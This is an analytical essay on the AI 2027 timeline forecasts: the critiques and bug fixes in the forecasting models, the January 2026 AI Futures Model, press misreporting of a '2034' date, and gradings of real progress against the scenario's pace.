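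The authors accepted most of this. They explained that the curve was a simplified picture of the story, and that Lifland had meant to replace it with a real output from the model but ran out of time. While preparing their reply, they found that a coding error had kept the curve from following its own rule. It lay at the edge of what the model produced in simulations that reached an SC in March 2027. They corrected the website and apologised.

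They also argued that the mistake had worked against them. The published curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's typical path to that date, so the new results would have looked like stronger support if they had plotted the model's path instead. This is probably true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because readers who compared new results with the curve thought they were testing a forecast when the curve was only an illustration.

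#### Judgment presented as data

Titotal also complained that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores had no direct effect on the forecast, because the authors guessed its upper limit and then used their own dates anyway. The authors defended both decisions as ordinary forecasting judgment, but they basically agreed that the RE-Bench step was pointless, blamed its inclusion on a lack of time, and left it out of their next model.

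More generally, titotal objected to people making life decisions based on a model with so little support, and thought the charts and supplements made it look more rigorous than it was. Lifland answered that people cannot avoid such decisions, since someone choosing whether to go to law school is already betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even without naming a date. He argued that the only alternative to a rough model is intuition, and the authors thought "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They nonetheless added a notice to the supplement saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

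The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique, but in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* he argued that titotal had sometimes demanded too close a match between the model and past data. That objection is fair for METR's trend, which could easily change direction, but less fair for AI's effect on the speed of research, where checking the model against past data exposed a mistake.

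### Why the models leaned early

When titotal ran the calculation backwards from 2025, it implied that AI tools had made researchers slower than they would have been without AI a few years earlier. The authors traced this to a bug. The model interpolated the speed of algorithmic progress between about 1.1 times the normal rate at the start and 8.5 times when the SC arrives. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 times the normal rate at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the total speed, which gives 3.06. The simulated AI therefore contributed far too much long before it could do a programmer's job. Fixing the bug alone would have delayed the median by about nine months.

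The April version also underestimated diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further advance takes more work. Lifland modeled this better in May 2025, which delayed the forecasts more than any of his other changes that month. In the simpler model with his inputs, this change, the bug fix and some smaller changes together cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

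Lifland had pushed his own median to 2030, later than the December 2028 of his preferred model, to allow for errors he could not identify. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post about its new model, he wrote that he was glad he had done so, and by then 2030 looked more accurate to him. Kokotajlo had allowed less for such errors. The benchmarks-and-gaps argument had been his main stated reason for moving his AGI median to 2028. If the model built on that argument had not overestimated how much AI would speed up research along the way, he would probably have chosen a later date, and the delay that newspapers later reported would have been shorter.

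## What changed in the January 2026 revision, and how it was reported

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two April models with one, the AI Futures Model, which covers both the automation of coding and the takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence). In early January the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and Inc magazine ran similar stories. The project published its correction on 27 January.

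The articles conflated the output of the group's model, Lifland's beliefs and Kokotajlo's beliefs, which had changed by different amounts. The model's dates moved most, mainly because the group had fixed it. Kokotajlo's dates moved about half as far, and he had announced most of that change before the model came out.

### How the new model works

The model tracks how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company. It divides the process into three stages but uses the same equations throughout.

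#### Automating coding

The first stage, which ends when an Automated Coder (AC) arrives, works much like the simpler of the April models. A forecaster extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon an AC would need, and the model then adjusts the pace for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and horizon doublings that get easier.

Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon an AC would need was 125 years of work at 80% reliability, and Kokotajlo's was three years. These figures are more than five doublings apart, but Lifland's inputs put the AC's arrival only about a year later than Kokotajlo's, partly because the late doublings take so little time. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the model's 33 inputs, the rate at which doublings get easier, can move the AC's predicted arrival from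 2028 to 2049.

In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that requiring a 125-year time horizon was too demanding. The reader said that METR had mostly tested AI systems with simple, general-purpose tools, and that a system that could build better tools for itself might split a huge project into small parts and check each one, so it could do far more than its measured horizon suggested. The team replied that METR had since tried other tools and become more confident in its results, but agreed that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

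#### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The model calculates the company's total research effort by multiplying its research taste by the rate at which it can run experiments. That rate depends on programming and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other, so a company with unlimited AI programmers would still have to wait for chips. Better coding therefore helps less and less, and most further acceleration has to come from choosing better experiments.

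The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves after that. To estimate that rate, the team looked at how fast AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance on various other measures.

One reader thought this treated research taste too much like general intelligence. He described taste as a feel for which experiments will be informative, which researchers acquire by running experiments and which becomes outdated as the field changes. An AI that had read every textbook would start with good taste but would need a steady supply of new results to keep it. The team doubted that adding this to the model would change the results much. The reader answered that the whole model was roughly a model of exploding research taste, so the way taste grows should matter a great deal. He seems right that it matters, at least for the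 third stage, though neither side tested how much it would change the dates.

#### The intelligence explosion

After the SAR arrives, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better AI has better research taste, which speeds up research, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is faster.

Let S be software efficiency, the factor by which better methods stretch a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. In the model, S grows at the rate

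dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If nothing improves except taste, R is proportional to S^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of S. Each doubling of research effort then takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

If m is larger than β, then b is below 1 and progress keeps accelerating, which the team calls a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's median inputs, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

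In the April takeoff model, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 2.8 years with that value and 7.4 years with the new one. Progress is faster in the actual simulations because the company keeps adding computing power and its coding keeps improving.

The inputs are very uncertain. In 38% of the new simulations, b was below 1, and in 17% it was below 0.7. A fast takeoff was more likely if coding was automated early, because some inputs control both. Among the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower b than the April model.

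### Where the five years came from

To measure the change, the AI Futures Project ran the old time horizon extension model and the new model once each, with every input set to Lifland's median. The predicted SC date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, a delay of almost five years. The team attributed the delay to four kinds of change.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for its inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
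| Less help from AI before the SC arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item has two parts. The first is diminishing returns, which the April model had left out. In that model, if AI made researchers permanently twice as productive, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new equation, a fixed amount of research effort produces slower and slower growth as S rises, so the benefit of a one-off boost fades. The second part is the exaggerated early boost from AI. The interpolation bug caused about half of that, and a deliberate choice that the authors now considered too optimistic caused the rest.

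Only 0.6 years of the delay clearly came from new measurements of AI, which showed that the 80% time horizons of new models had grown more slowly than Lifland's April inputs implied. Even that figure may be too high, because the calculation ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% level. The item on computing power and staff is harder to classify, since a lower projection could reflect either events in the industry or a more careful look at old facts. If we count that whole item and all the new input estimates as new information, three of the five years still came from changes to how the model works.

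The revision was therefore weak evidence that AI progress had slowed, and much stronger evidence that the April models had been wrong, in ways their authors could have found at the time.

The five-year figure also depends on starting from the superexponential version of the April model. With constant doublings, the April model's date was September 2028, which makes the delay three and a quarter years. The team preferred the superexponential comparison because doublings also get easier in the new model with Lifland's median inputs. The medians of the full simulations were also five years apart. The April model gave even odds of an SC by August 2027, and the new model gave a 9% chance by then.

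The announcement now says that full coding automation will take three to five years longer than in the April model. Readers who saw it in its first week may have seen a smaller figure, since early commenters quoted it as saying about three years. On 8 January, the team corrected an error in its comparison that had made the new SC dates slightly too early.

Commenters disagreed about the change. One, a physician, approved of changing a forecast because the model had improved, even without new data, and compared it to the way doctors refine models of patients' risk. Another said that a delay of about four years had damaged their trust in the group's forecasting, and asked for smaller predictions that anyone could check before 2031. Both reactions are reasonable. Lifland and Kokotajlo were right to fix the model, but the size of the correction is a reason to be cautious about the precision of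 the new dates too.

### What Kokotajlo believed

Kokotajlo's own median forecasts were late 2029 for the AC and December 2030 for AGI. In the reasoning he wrote up for the December announcement, he began by admitting that he didn't know whether his forecast should be earlier or later than the model's.

Intuitively, he favoured earlier dates. He felt that the AC could not be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five years and how fast coding agents had improved in the past year. He expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, delayed by a year or two, with a smaller lead for the top company. That would put the SC in 2028 or early 2029.

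With his inputs, the model's median for the AC was not much later than this. His intuition and the model disagreed mostly about later dates. Someone who feels sure that the AC will arrive within five years gives little probability to most of the 2030s, but a median in late 2029 puts almost half of the probability in 2030 or later. Kokotajlo concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He did not trust it much, especially on takeoff, but said there was no single method he trusted more.

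#### Other ways to get a date

He compared the model's date with some simpler calculations.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with his inputs | AC in late 2029 |
| The same, but every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long | AC in 2034 |
| Equal doublings of about four months, the recent pace | AC in 2030 |
| AI revenue grows until it is most of the world economy | Early 2030s |

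The revenue calculation starts from about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies, with revenue growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would pass $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this calculation some weight, but less than he gave the model, because every earlier technology boom levelled off long before it took over the economy.

The second and third rows differ by four years because of a disagreement about why METR's time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. If this was the start of the upward bend that the model predicts, the AC could be close. Kokotajlo thought that explanation plausible but unlikely, because scores on other benchmarks had also been rising faster, and the theory gives no reason for those to bend upwards. He thought it more likely that companies had got a temporary boost from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. They could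 not keep expanding it so fast once it used most of their training compute, so he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

He was also nervous about relying on METR's measurements at all. The people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones, and its curve-fitting method could occasionally lower an AI's time horizon when the AI got better at some tasks. He doubted either problem made a huge difference. He worried more that, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time, METR might give up by 2027, just when he would most want to know whether the curve was bending.

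He would rather have extended a trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, but no regular series of good studies existed. A good study every six months would have let him estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive.

#### Missing abilities

Sceptics often argue that current methods lack something essential. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most such claims because he thought deep learning had kept overcoming its supposed limits. The two he took seriously were that today's AI systems do not keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. He thought both problems might be solved within a few years, but would not have been surprised if researchers had made only a small part of the progress needed.

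He was not sure that AI needed either ability to automate most AI research. A company could often retrain its models on what thousands of working copies had learned, which might make up for each copy's slow learning. If that was enough to speed up research dramatically, AI could then help find the missing methods.

A reader asked about the scenario's AI that never stops learning, which appears in January 2027. Kokotajlo guessed that developers would mostly solve continual learning by January 2029 or 2030. Some Anthropic employees had said it would happen in 2026. He thought they were probably wrong, but that if they were right, events were exactly on the scenario's schedule. He called *AI 2027* "still basically right" in its sequence of events, but expected it to take about two years longer.

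#### Private information

As his last consideration, Kokotajlo said he had private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to revisit the forecast in one to three months, when he could learn more, and expected to move it earlier.

That is hard to reconcile with leaving the median where it was. A forecaster who expects new information to shorten a timeline on average should shorten it now. Kokotajlo may have thought that his wish to err on the side of caution, which he took to mean later dates, offset the private information. But then he should have expected no change on average when he returned to the question. He may also have wanted to avoid publishing a date he could not explain, in which case the December figure was slightly later than he believed.

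The AI Futures Project shortened its dates in April, and Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved to mid-2028. Its published reasons were newly measured models and METR's revised data, so the change does not show whether the private information was reliable.

He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, both somewhat higher than the model's figures. He also shifted some probability towards a faster takeoff. He doubted the model's link between early automation and fast takeoff because, if the AC took a long time to arrive, companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then that the final steps might go extremely quickly.

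Kokotajlo said in advance what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. He also wanted better data on coding uplift and on how much AI systems gain from extra working time compared with people. Readers can check whether he later followed his own rules, which makes the January forecast easier to assess than most of his earlier ones.

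### How 2034 became his date

The date that spread most widely was 2034, for superintelligence. It came from the projection shown first on the model's website, a single run with each input set to Lifland's median. A note in the top left corner identified the inputs as Lifland's. Reporters treated 2034 as Kokotajlo's forecast, though he never gave it as his median.

The 2034 date for superintelligence came from a single run of the model, not from the full simulations, and it was not Lifland's median either. His median for AGI, meaning AI that matches top experts, was January 2035. Superintelligence is a harder milestone, so his median for it could not have been 2034. Lifland adjusted the simulated dates by hand, moving AGI about a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

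#### Mode, median and milestone

In its correction, the AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo and compared the new model's date with the most likely year in the old forecast. The table shows how much the delay depends on which dates are compared. Where a forecaster gave only a year, the delay is calculated using the middle of that year.

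| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story, then in the website's default run | End of 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for automated coding | 2030 (SC) | Mid-2032 (AC) | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for automated coding | 2028 (SC) | Late 2029 (AC) | Nearly 1.5 years |

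The last two rows somewhat understate the delay, because the AC is an easier milestone than the SC. Even so, Kokotajlo changed his mind far less than a reader would guess from "2027" and "2034".

#### What the articles got right and wrong

The Guardian's story, as the Irish Examiner republished it, was more careful than the correction suggests. The project listed the Guardian among the outlets that had implied confidence in 2027. But the article said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. It gave no figure for those longer timelines, so readers could compare 2034 only with 2027.

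The article also didn't explain why the forecast had changed. It quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, who said that many people had lengthened their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were, and that real-world inertia would slow society's transformation. Those points are sensible, but they have little to do with the missing diminishing returns and faulty interpolation that had moved the model's dates.

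The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* did print Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030". It presented the post containing that estimate as his explanation of the new model, although he had written it in November, more than a month before the model came out. In the post he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, which readers would naturally have taken as the reason the model's dates were later. The article also described the delay as about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, without explaining that the three years applied to coding.

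Both newspapers noted that the new forecast contained no date for the destruction of humanity, as if the group had withdrawn one. The AI Futures Model covers only what AI can do, so it does not forecast the scenario's darker ending.

Other outlets added errors when they rewrote the story. The Guardian reported that AI kills everyone by mid-2030 in the scenario's darker ending, but TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), published on 7 January, changed the date to "the mid-2030s". Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, though even the darker ending puts it in 2030.

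#### News that was two months old

Most of the change in Kokotajlo's timelines was already public by November 2025. Based on the midpoints in Lifland's chart, his median for AGI had moved two years since April, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The January revision moved it later by less than six months, and some or all of that may come from stating the date more precisely.

His November post had also drawn commentary. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry about having been "sold a bill of goods". A median of around 2030 puts the odds of AGI by the end of that year at roughly even, so Marcus overstated the agreement. His claim that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which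 ends in January 2029, was even less justified, because Kokotajlo still considered AGI by then a serious possibility.

The misunderstanding was common enough by 22 November that Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the most likely year to the scenario. They wrote that their medians had been "somewhat longer", but gave no dates in the text. A reporter who read the note in January would have learned that 2027 was the wrong starting point, but not what the right one was.

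The new model and the pace of events probably both contributed to Kokotajlo's longer timelines, but he did not say how much of the change came from each. In November he pointed to the pace of events, and in December he gave the model as the reason. The model could have influenced him despite the early announcement. Lifland had already used its intermediate results to revise his own forecast in November, and Kokotajlo worked on the same project.

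#### The correction

The team accepted some of the blame for the confusion in its correction. It also changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs. In the comments under a copy of the correction, the AI Futures Project said it had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake. A reader suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors instead.

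The project could have prevented many of these errors. It had named its scenario after the most likely year and opened the new website with the later of its two lead forecasters' projections. Neither choice was dishonest, and the details were public, but journalists on a deadline were always likely to compare the two most visible dates.

The mistake was still being repeated months after it was corrected. On 12 October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had in January moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 was the mode, and 2034 was for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs. By the time the article appeared, Kokotajlo had been moving his dates earlier for six months.

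## Progress measured against the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Model replaced earlier assumptions with new ones whose quality nobody could yet judge. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo tried a check that needs much less modelling, comparing the actual events of 2025 with what they and their co-authors had described for that year in *AI 2027*.

A forecaster using this method writes a detailed path for the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving along the path and moves the remaining dates earlier or later to match. A pace of 1 means events are exactly on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. The pace is meaningless if events have gone in another direction altogether, and the forecaster has to judge separately whether that has happened.

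### The February 2026 grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events up to the end of 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results varied widely between measures.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
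| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth of 80% time horizons | Pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |
| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Pace of 1 | Well behind |
| Growth of computing power | Pace of 1 | Mostly on pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score rose from 72% to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of the 13 that AI 2027 predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that survey respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark.

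Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, while valuation grew more slowly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said the two together averaged 80% of the predicted pace, with valuation at 44%, which implies about 116% for revenue. He added that, a few months after the grading, valuations were already close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gave for April 2026. A private company's official valuation changes mainly when it raises money, so this measure can look far behind one month and on schedule the next.

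The largest training run may have been an exception to the good result on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had trained anything substantially bigger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

#### The 17% score for research uplift

Uplift in AI software research had the lowest score, at 17%. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. It also argued that the 65% average mostly reflected less relevant measures, such as benchmarks and data centres.

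Kokotajlo replied that the score made progress look slower than it was. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. He and Lifland then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, the scenario's starting point. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. He said that uplift had risen at a similar rate to the one they had expected, but from a lower starting point.

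As a hypothetical example, suppose the scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 over a period when it actually rose from 1 to 1.25. The actual gain is 83% of the predicted gain. But measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, uplift has risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain.

Kokotajlo's defence is fair about the rate of improvement, but a lower starting point still delays everything that depends on uplift. In the same example, the true figure would take twice as long as the scenario allowed to reach 1.5. The bigger problem is that nobody can measure uplift well. Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of 2x uplift for coding, which implies much less for research as a whole. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that staff estimates for one Anthropic model ranged from a 30% to a 700% speed-up.

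#### Two curves for the time horizon

There are two figures for time horizons because titotal had found that the curve on the *AI 2027* website was misdrawn. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve, and 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Both curves reach that milestone in the same month, so the model's path, which starts more slowly, has to rise faster later.

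Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that their newer model would have given a figure between the two. The choice of model matters more by the end of 2026, when an AI progressing at the scenario's pace should have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks according to the April model, but about a year, or 17 times as long, according to the new one. A reader asked which of these was the prediction. The scenario's date for the superhuman coder does not determine which, so a verdict of "on pace" depends partly on the model the grader uses to fill in the path to that date.

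#### The descriptions

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the scenario's prose and judged most of it to be on schedule. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food or sum a spreadsheet, but that few people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and demonstrated it booking a trip, but it attracted few users. Specialised coding agents did much better, as predicted, although people did not often give them instructions through Slack or Teams as they do in the scenario.

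AI 2027 overestimated how far the leading company would be ahead of its rivals. The fictional OpenBrain leads by three to nine months, whereas the graders put the real lead among American companies at two months at most. The graders also agreed with a reader who pointed out a difference they had forgotten to mention. The public was getting new coding models soon after the companies' own staff, rather than many months later as in the scenario.

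Some of the marks were generous. The graders counted bioweapon abilities as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved to stricter safety levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. Another reader asked how claims about OpenBrain's Agent-1 could be mostly right when, on the April chart, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, which no public model had reached. The scenario said that models would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. The graders accepted that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode might count against this, but could not decide how far users had provoked it. They also admitted that their account of how companies train models was an easy prediction, because it was already true when they published it.

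### What the average depends on

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined 15 numerical predictions, 7 of which concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. They instead grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%.

They wanted abilities to count for more because computing power is an input. They were fairly confident about how much of it companies would have, but much less sure how capable an AI it would produce. This weighting is sensible, and it gave them the less flattering answer. The same 15 results can support quite different forecasts depending on how they are weighted. The table applies each average to two dates in the scenario, counting from April 2025.

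| Average used | Pace | January 2027 becomes | December 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of the groups | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The scenario's January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), until December 2027. The scenario's December 2027 is 32 months after April 2025, and reaching it would take about 49 months, until May 2029. The scenario's takeoff fills most of 2027, so at this pace it would run from late 2027 to the first half of 2029.

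Kokotajlo's median was later than the scenario, so a pace below 100% does not by itself mean he had been too optimistic. In April 2025 he expected the superhuman coder in 2028. If that means mid-2028, he expected the scenario's 23 months of progress to March 2027 to take 39 months, a pace of 59%. Lifland's median of 2030 implies 37%. A measured pace of 65% was therefore slightly faster than Kokotajlo had expected and much faster than Lifland had. On this evidence alone, neither had a reason to move his date for automated coding later.

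### Why the authors' own estimate was later

Lifland and Kokotajlo had measured the pace in a year when AI companies were adding chips and staff very quickly. They expected both to grow more slowly later, so they did not simply adopt the stretched dates.

To allow for this, they first adjusted the AI Futures Model so that, without a slowdown in chips or hiring, its takeoff matched the stretched dates. When they added the slowdown back, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It started about half a year later and lasted two years instead of about a year and a half.

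This estimate came two weeks after the AI Futures Project corrected the press coverage. Even the adjusted start of the takeoff was earlier than 2029, the median Kokotajlo had just published for the full automation of coding. The method also gave a slower takeoff from there to superintelligence than the roughly one year he expected.

### The August 2026 regrading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) repeated the exercise in August. It found that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% as its main figure. It took the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for the Automated Coder, which becomes mid-2027 at a 75% pace. A 70% pace gives October 2027, and a 90% pace gives March 2027. Kokotajlo also considered a 60% pace, which gives early 2028.

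If progress averaged 65% of the scenario's speed up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to August 2026, it must have run at nearly 90% in 2026. That figure is rough because the graders had changed the set of predictions, which makes the two averages hard to compare. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had a poor result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. This was a reasonable choice, since old predictions are of little use for measuring current speed.

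AI 2027's biggest numerical error was its forecast that more people would name AI as an important issue in a particular survey, which showed no change. The AI Futures Project thought AI was clearly more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether it had picked a bad measure. But forecasters should not be quick to overrule a measure they chose in advance because of an impression. The error hardly matters for the timelines, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. Excluding the survey result would raise the estimated pace of progress.

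The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", still looked accurate, but its section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", did not. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The graders were not experts on China, but thought they would have heard if this had happened. The same section was more accurate in its technical claims. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the real gap was about seven months according to one index of benchmark results. The graders still considered the scenario's figure for China's share of the world's computing power, 12%, a reasonable estimate.

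They also marked down their prediction about security. By mid-2026 in the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees. The graders judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet fit that description because they were not secure against current AI agents, although the companies might be guarding their models' weights better than their other systems.

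Both misses concern how a government or a company responds to AI. They matter to the scenario's plot, in which China steals OpenBrain's model, but they affect the date of automated coding less. Kokotajlo used the 75% pace as one piece of evidence when he set his August forecast, and it moved his median for the Automated Coder one month earlier.

### Checks by other people

Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the measures and the averaging method, estimated the values that nobody could observe, and graded the scenario's qualitative descriptions. They published their spreadsheet, so anyone can check the revenue figures or benchmark scores. Their judgment most affects the scores for uplift and for the descriptions. Several other people have compared the scenario with events, but none has scored all the same predictions from scratch.

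*Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)*, posted on LessWrong in October, concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". One prediction was that AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later. But August was only about four months after the scenario was published, so a one-month delay means progress at 80% of the predicted pace, which is not far from the official gradings. At that pace, events predicted for January 2027 would slip to about June.

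Commenters thought even this assessment was too generous. The OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the test. For SWE-bench, the post used scores from models that made many attempts in parallel, which one commenter argued should not count. The same commenter calculated that progress was at least a third slower than predicted, and more than 60% slower on the most recent trend. Much of the disagreement was about which benchmark scores to accept.

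In April 2026, a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to Kokotajlo or his co-authors launched a more ambitious check, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which splits the scenario into 53 predictions. AI agents collect evidence about each prediction every week, and the consultant approves any change of status.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
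| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. Excluding predictions that were still emerging or not yet testable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. Neither figure measures the pace of progress, and the tracker is not fully independent, because its author used the AI Futures Project's grading as one of the reference points.

The tracker's author saw a pattern of "risks before capabilities": most predictions about AI's abilities were late, but those about security and government were often early. The table does not show this clearly, since it lists only four predictions as behind. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The tracker matched this to the scenario's Agent-2, from early 2027, and rated it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027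 Update* (2026) instead compared it with a passage about Agent-1, from late 2025, in which a model trained to code is also good at hacking, which would make it a few months late. Finding software flaws is also an ability, so the example could belong to either side of the pattern.

FutureSearch's forecasters, who had contributed the most cautious dates to the original timelines supplement, found the scenario far-fetched in April 2025 but a year later saw an "unnerving number of parallels". Their earlier caution makes this reaction more informative than a supporter's would be. In the scenario, the US Department of Defense starts to work directly with the leading AI company, and officials later push out staff who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in February 2026 the Defense Secretary designated the whole company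 a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge blocked the designation.

These are loose matches. In the scenario, the government draws the leading AI company closer, whereas the real government tried to blacklist one. OpenAI, which accepted the terms, fits the story better. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right and that China had been largely absent. After weighing the evidence, it moved its own forecast for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

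### One pace for an accelerating story

A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, things continue much as before until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to doing most office work. Even if the first story proves correct, that does not imply the second will. A sceptic in the discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* similarly said that his expectations began to differ much from the scenario's only at the start of 2027, when AI no longer needs people to keep research going. Checking predictions that both sides would have made in 2025 cannot show which side is right, but it is still useful because it can reveal whether a forecaster has badly misjudged the current speed of progress.

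Applying a single pace to the whole scenario is compatible with accelerating progress. If the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, and real progress is 65% as fast as the scenario's at every level of ability, then AI passes through the same stages, including the acceleration. Each stage takes 1.54 times as long, so the stretched dates are exactly right.

The assumption of a constant pace fails if the shortfall differs between stages. Chips and staff follow their own schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected for them. AI's speedup of research is more of a problem, because it contributes little in 2025 but drives almost all progress in 2027. If AI helps research less than AI 2027 predicted, a pace measured in 2025 will be too high for the takeoff; if it helps more, the pace will be too low. By 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates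 that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A constant 75% of the scenario's pace would have put it about five months behind.

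## The forecasts of April, August and November 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their timelines three times in the ten months after the January headlines, and his dates moved earlier each time.

| Update | Change in Kokotajlo's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Automated Coder (AC): late 2029 to mid-2028 | Time horizons kept growing fast |
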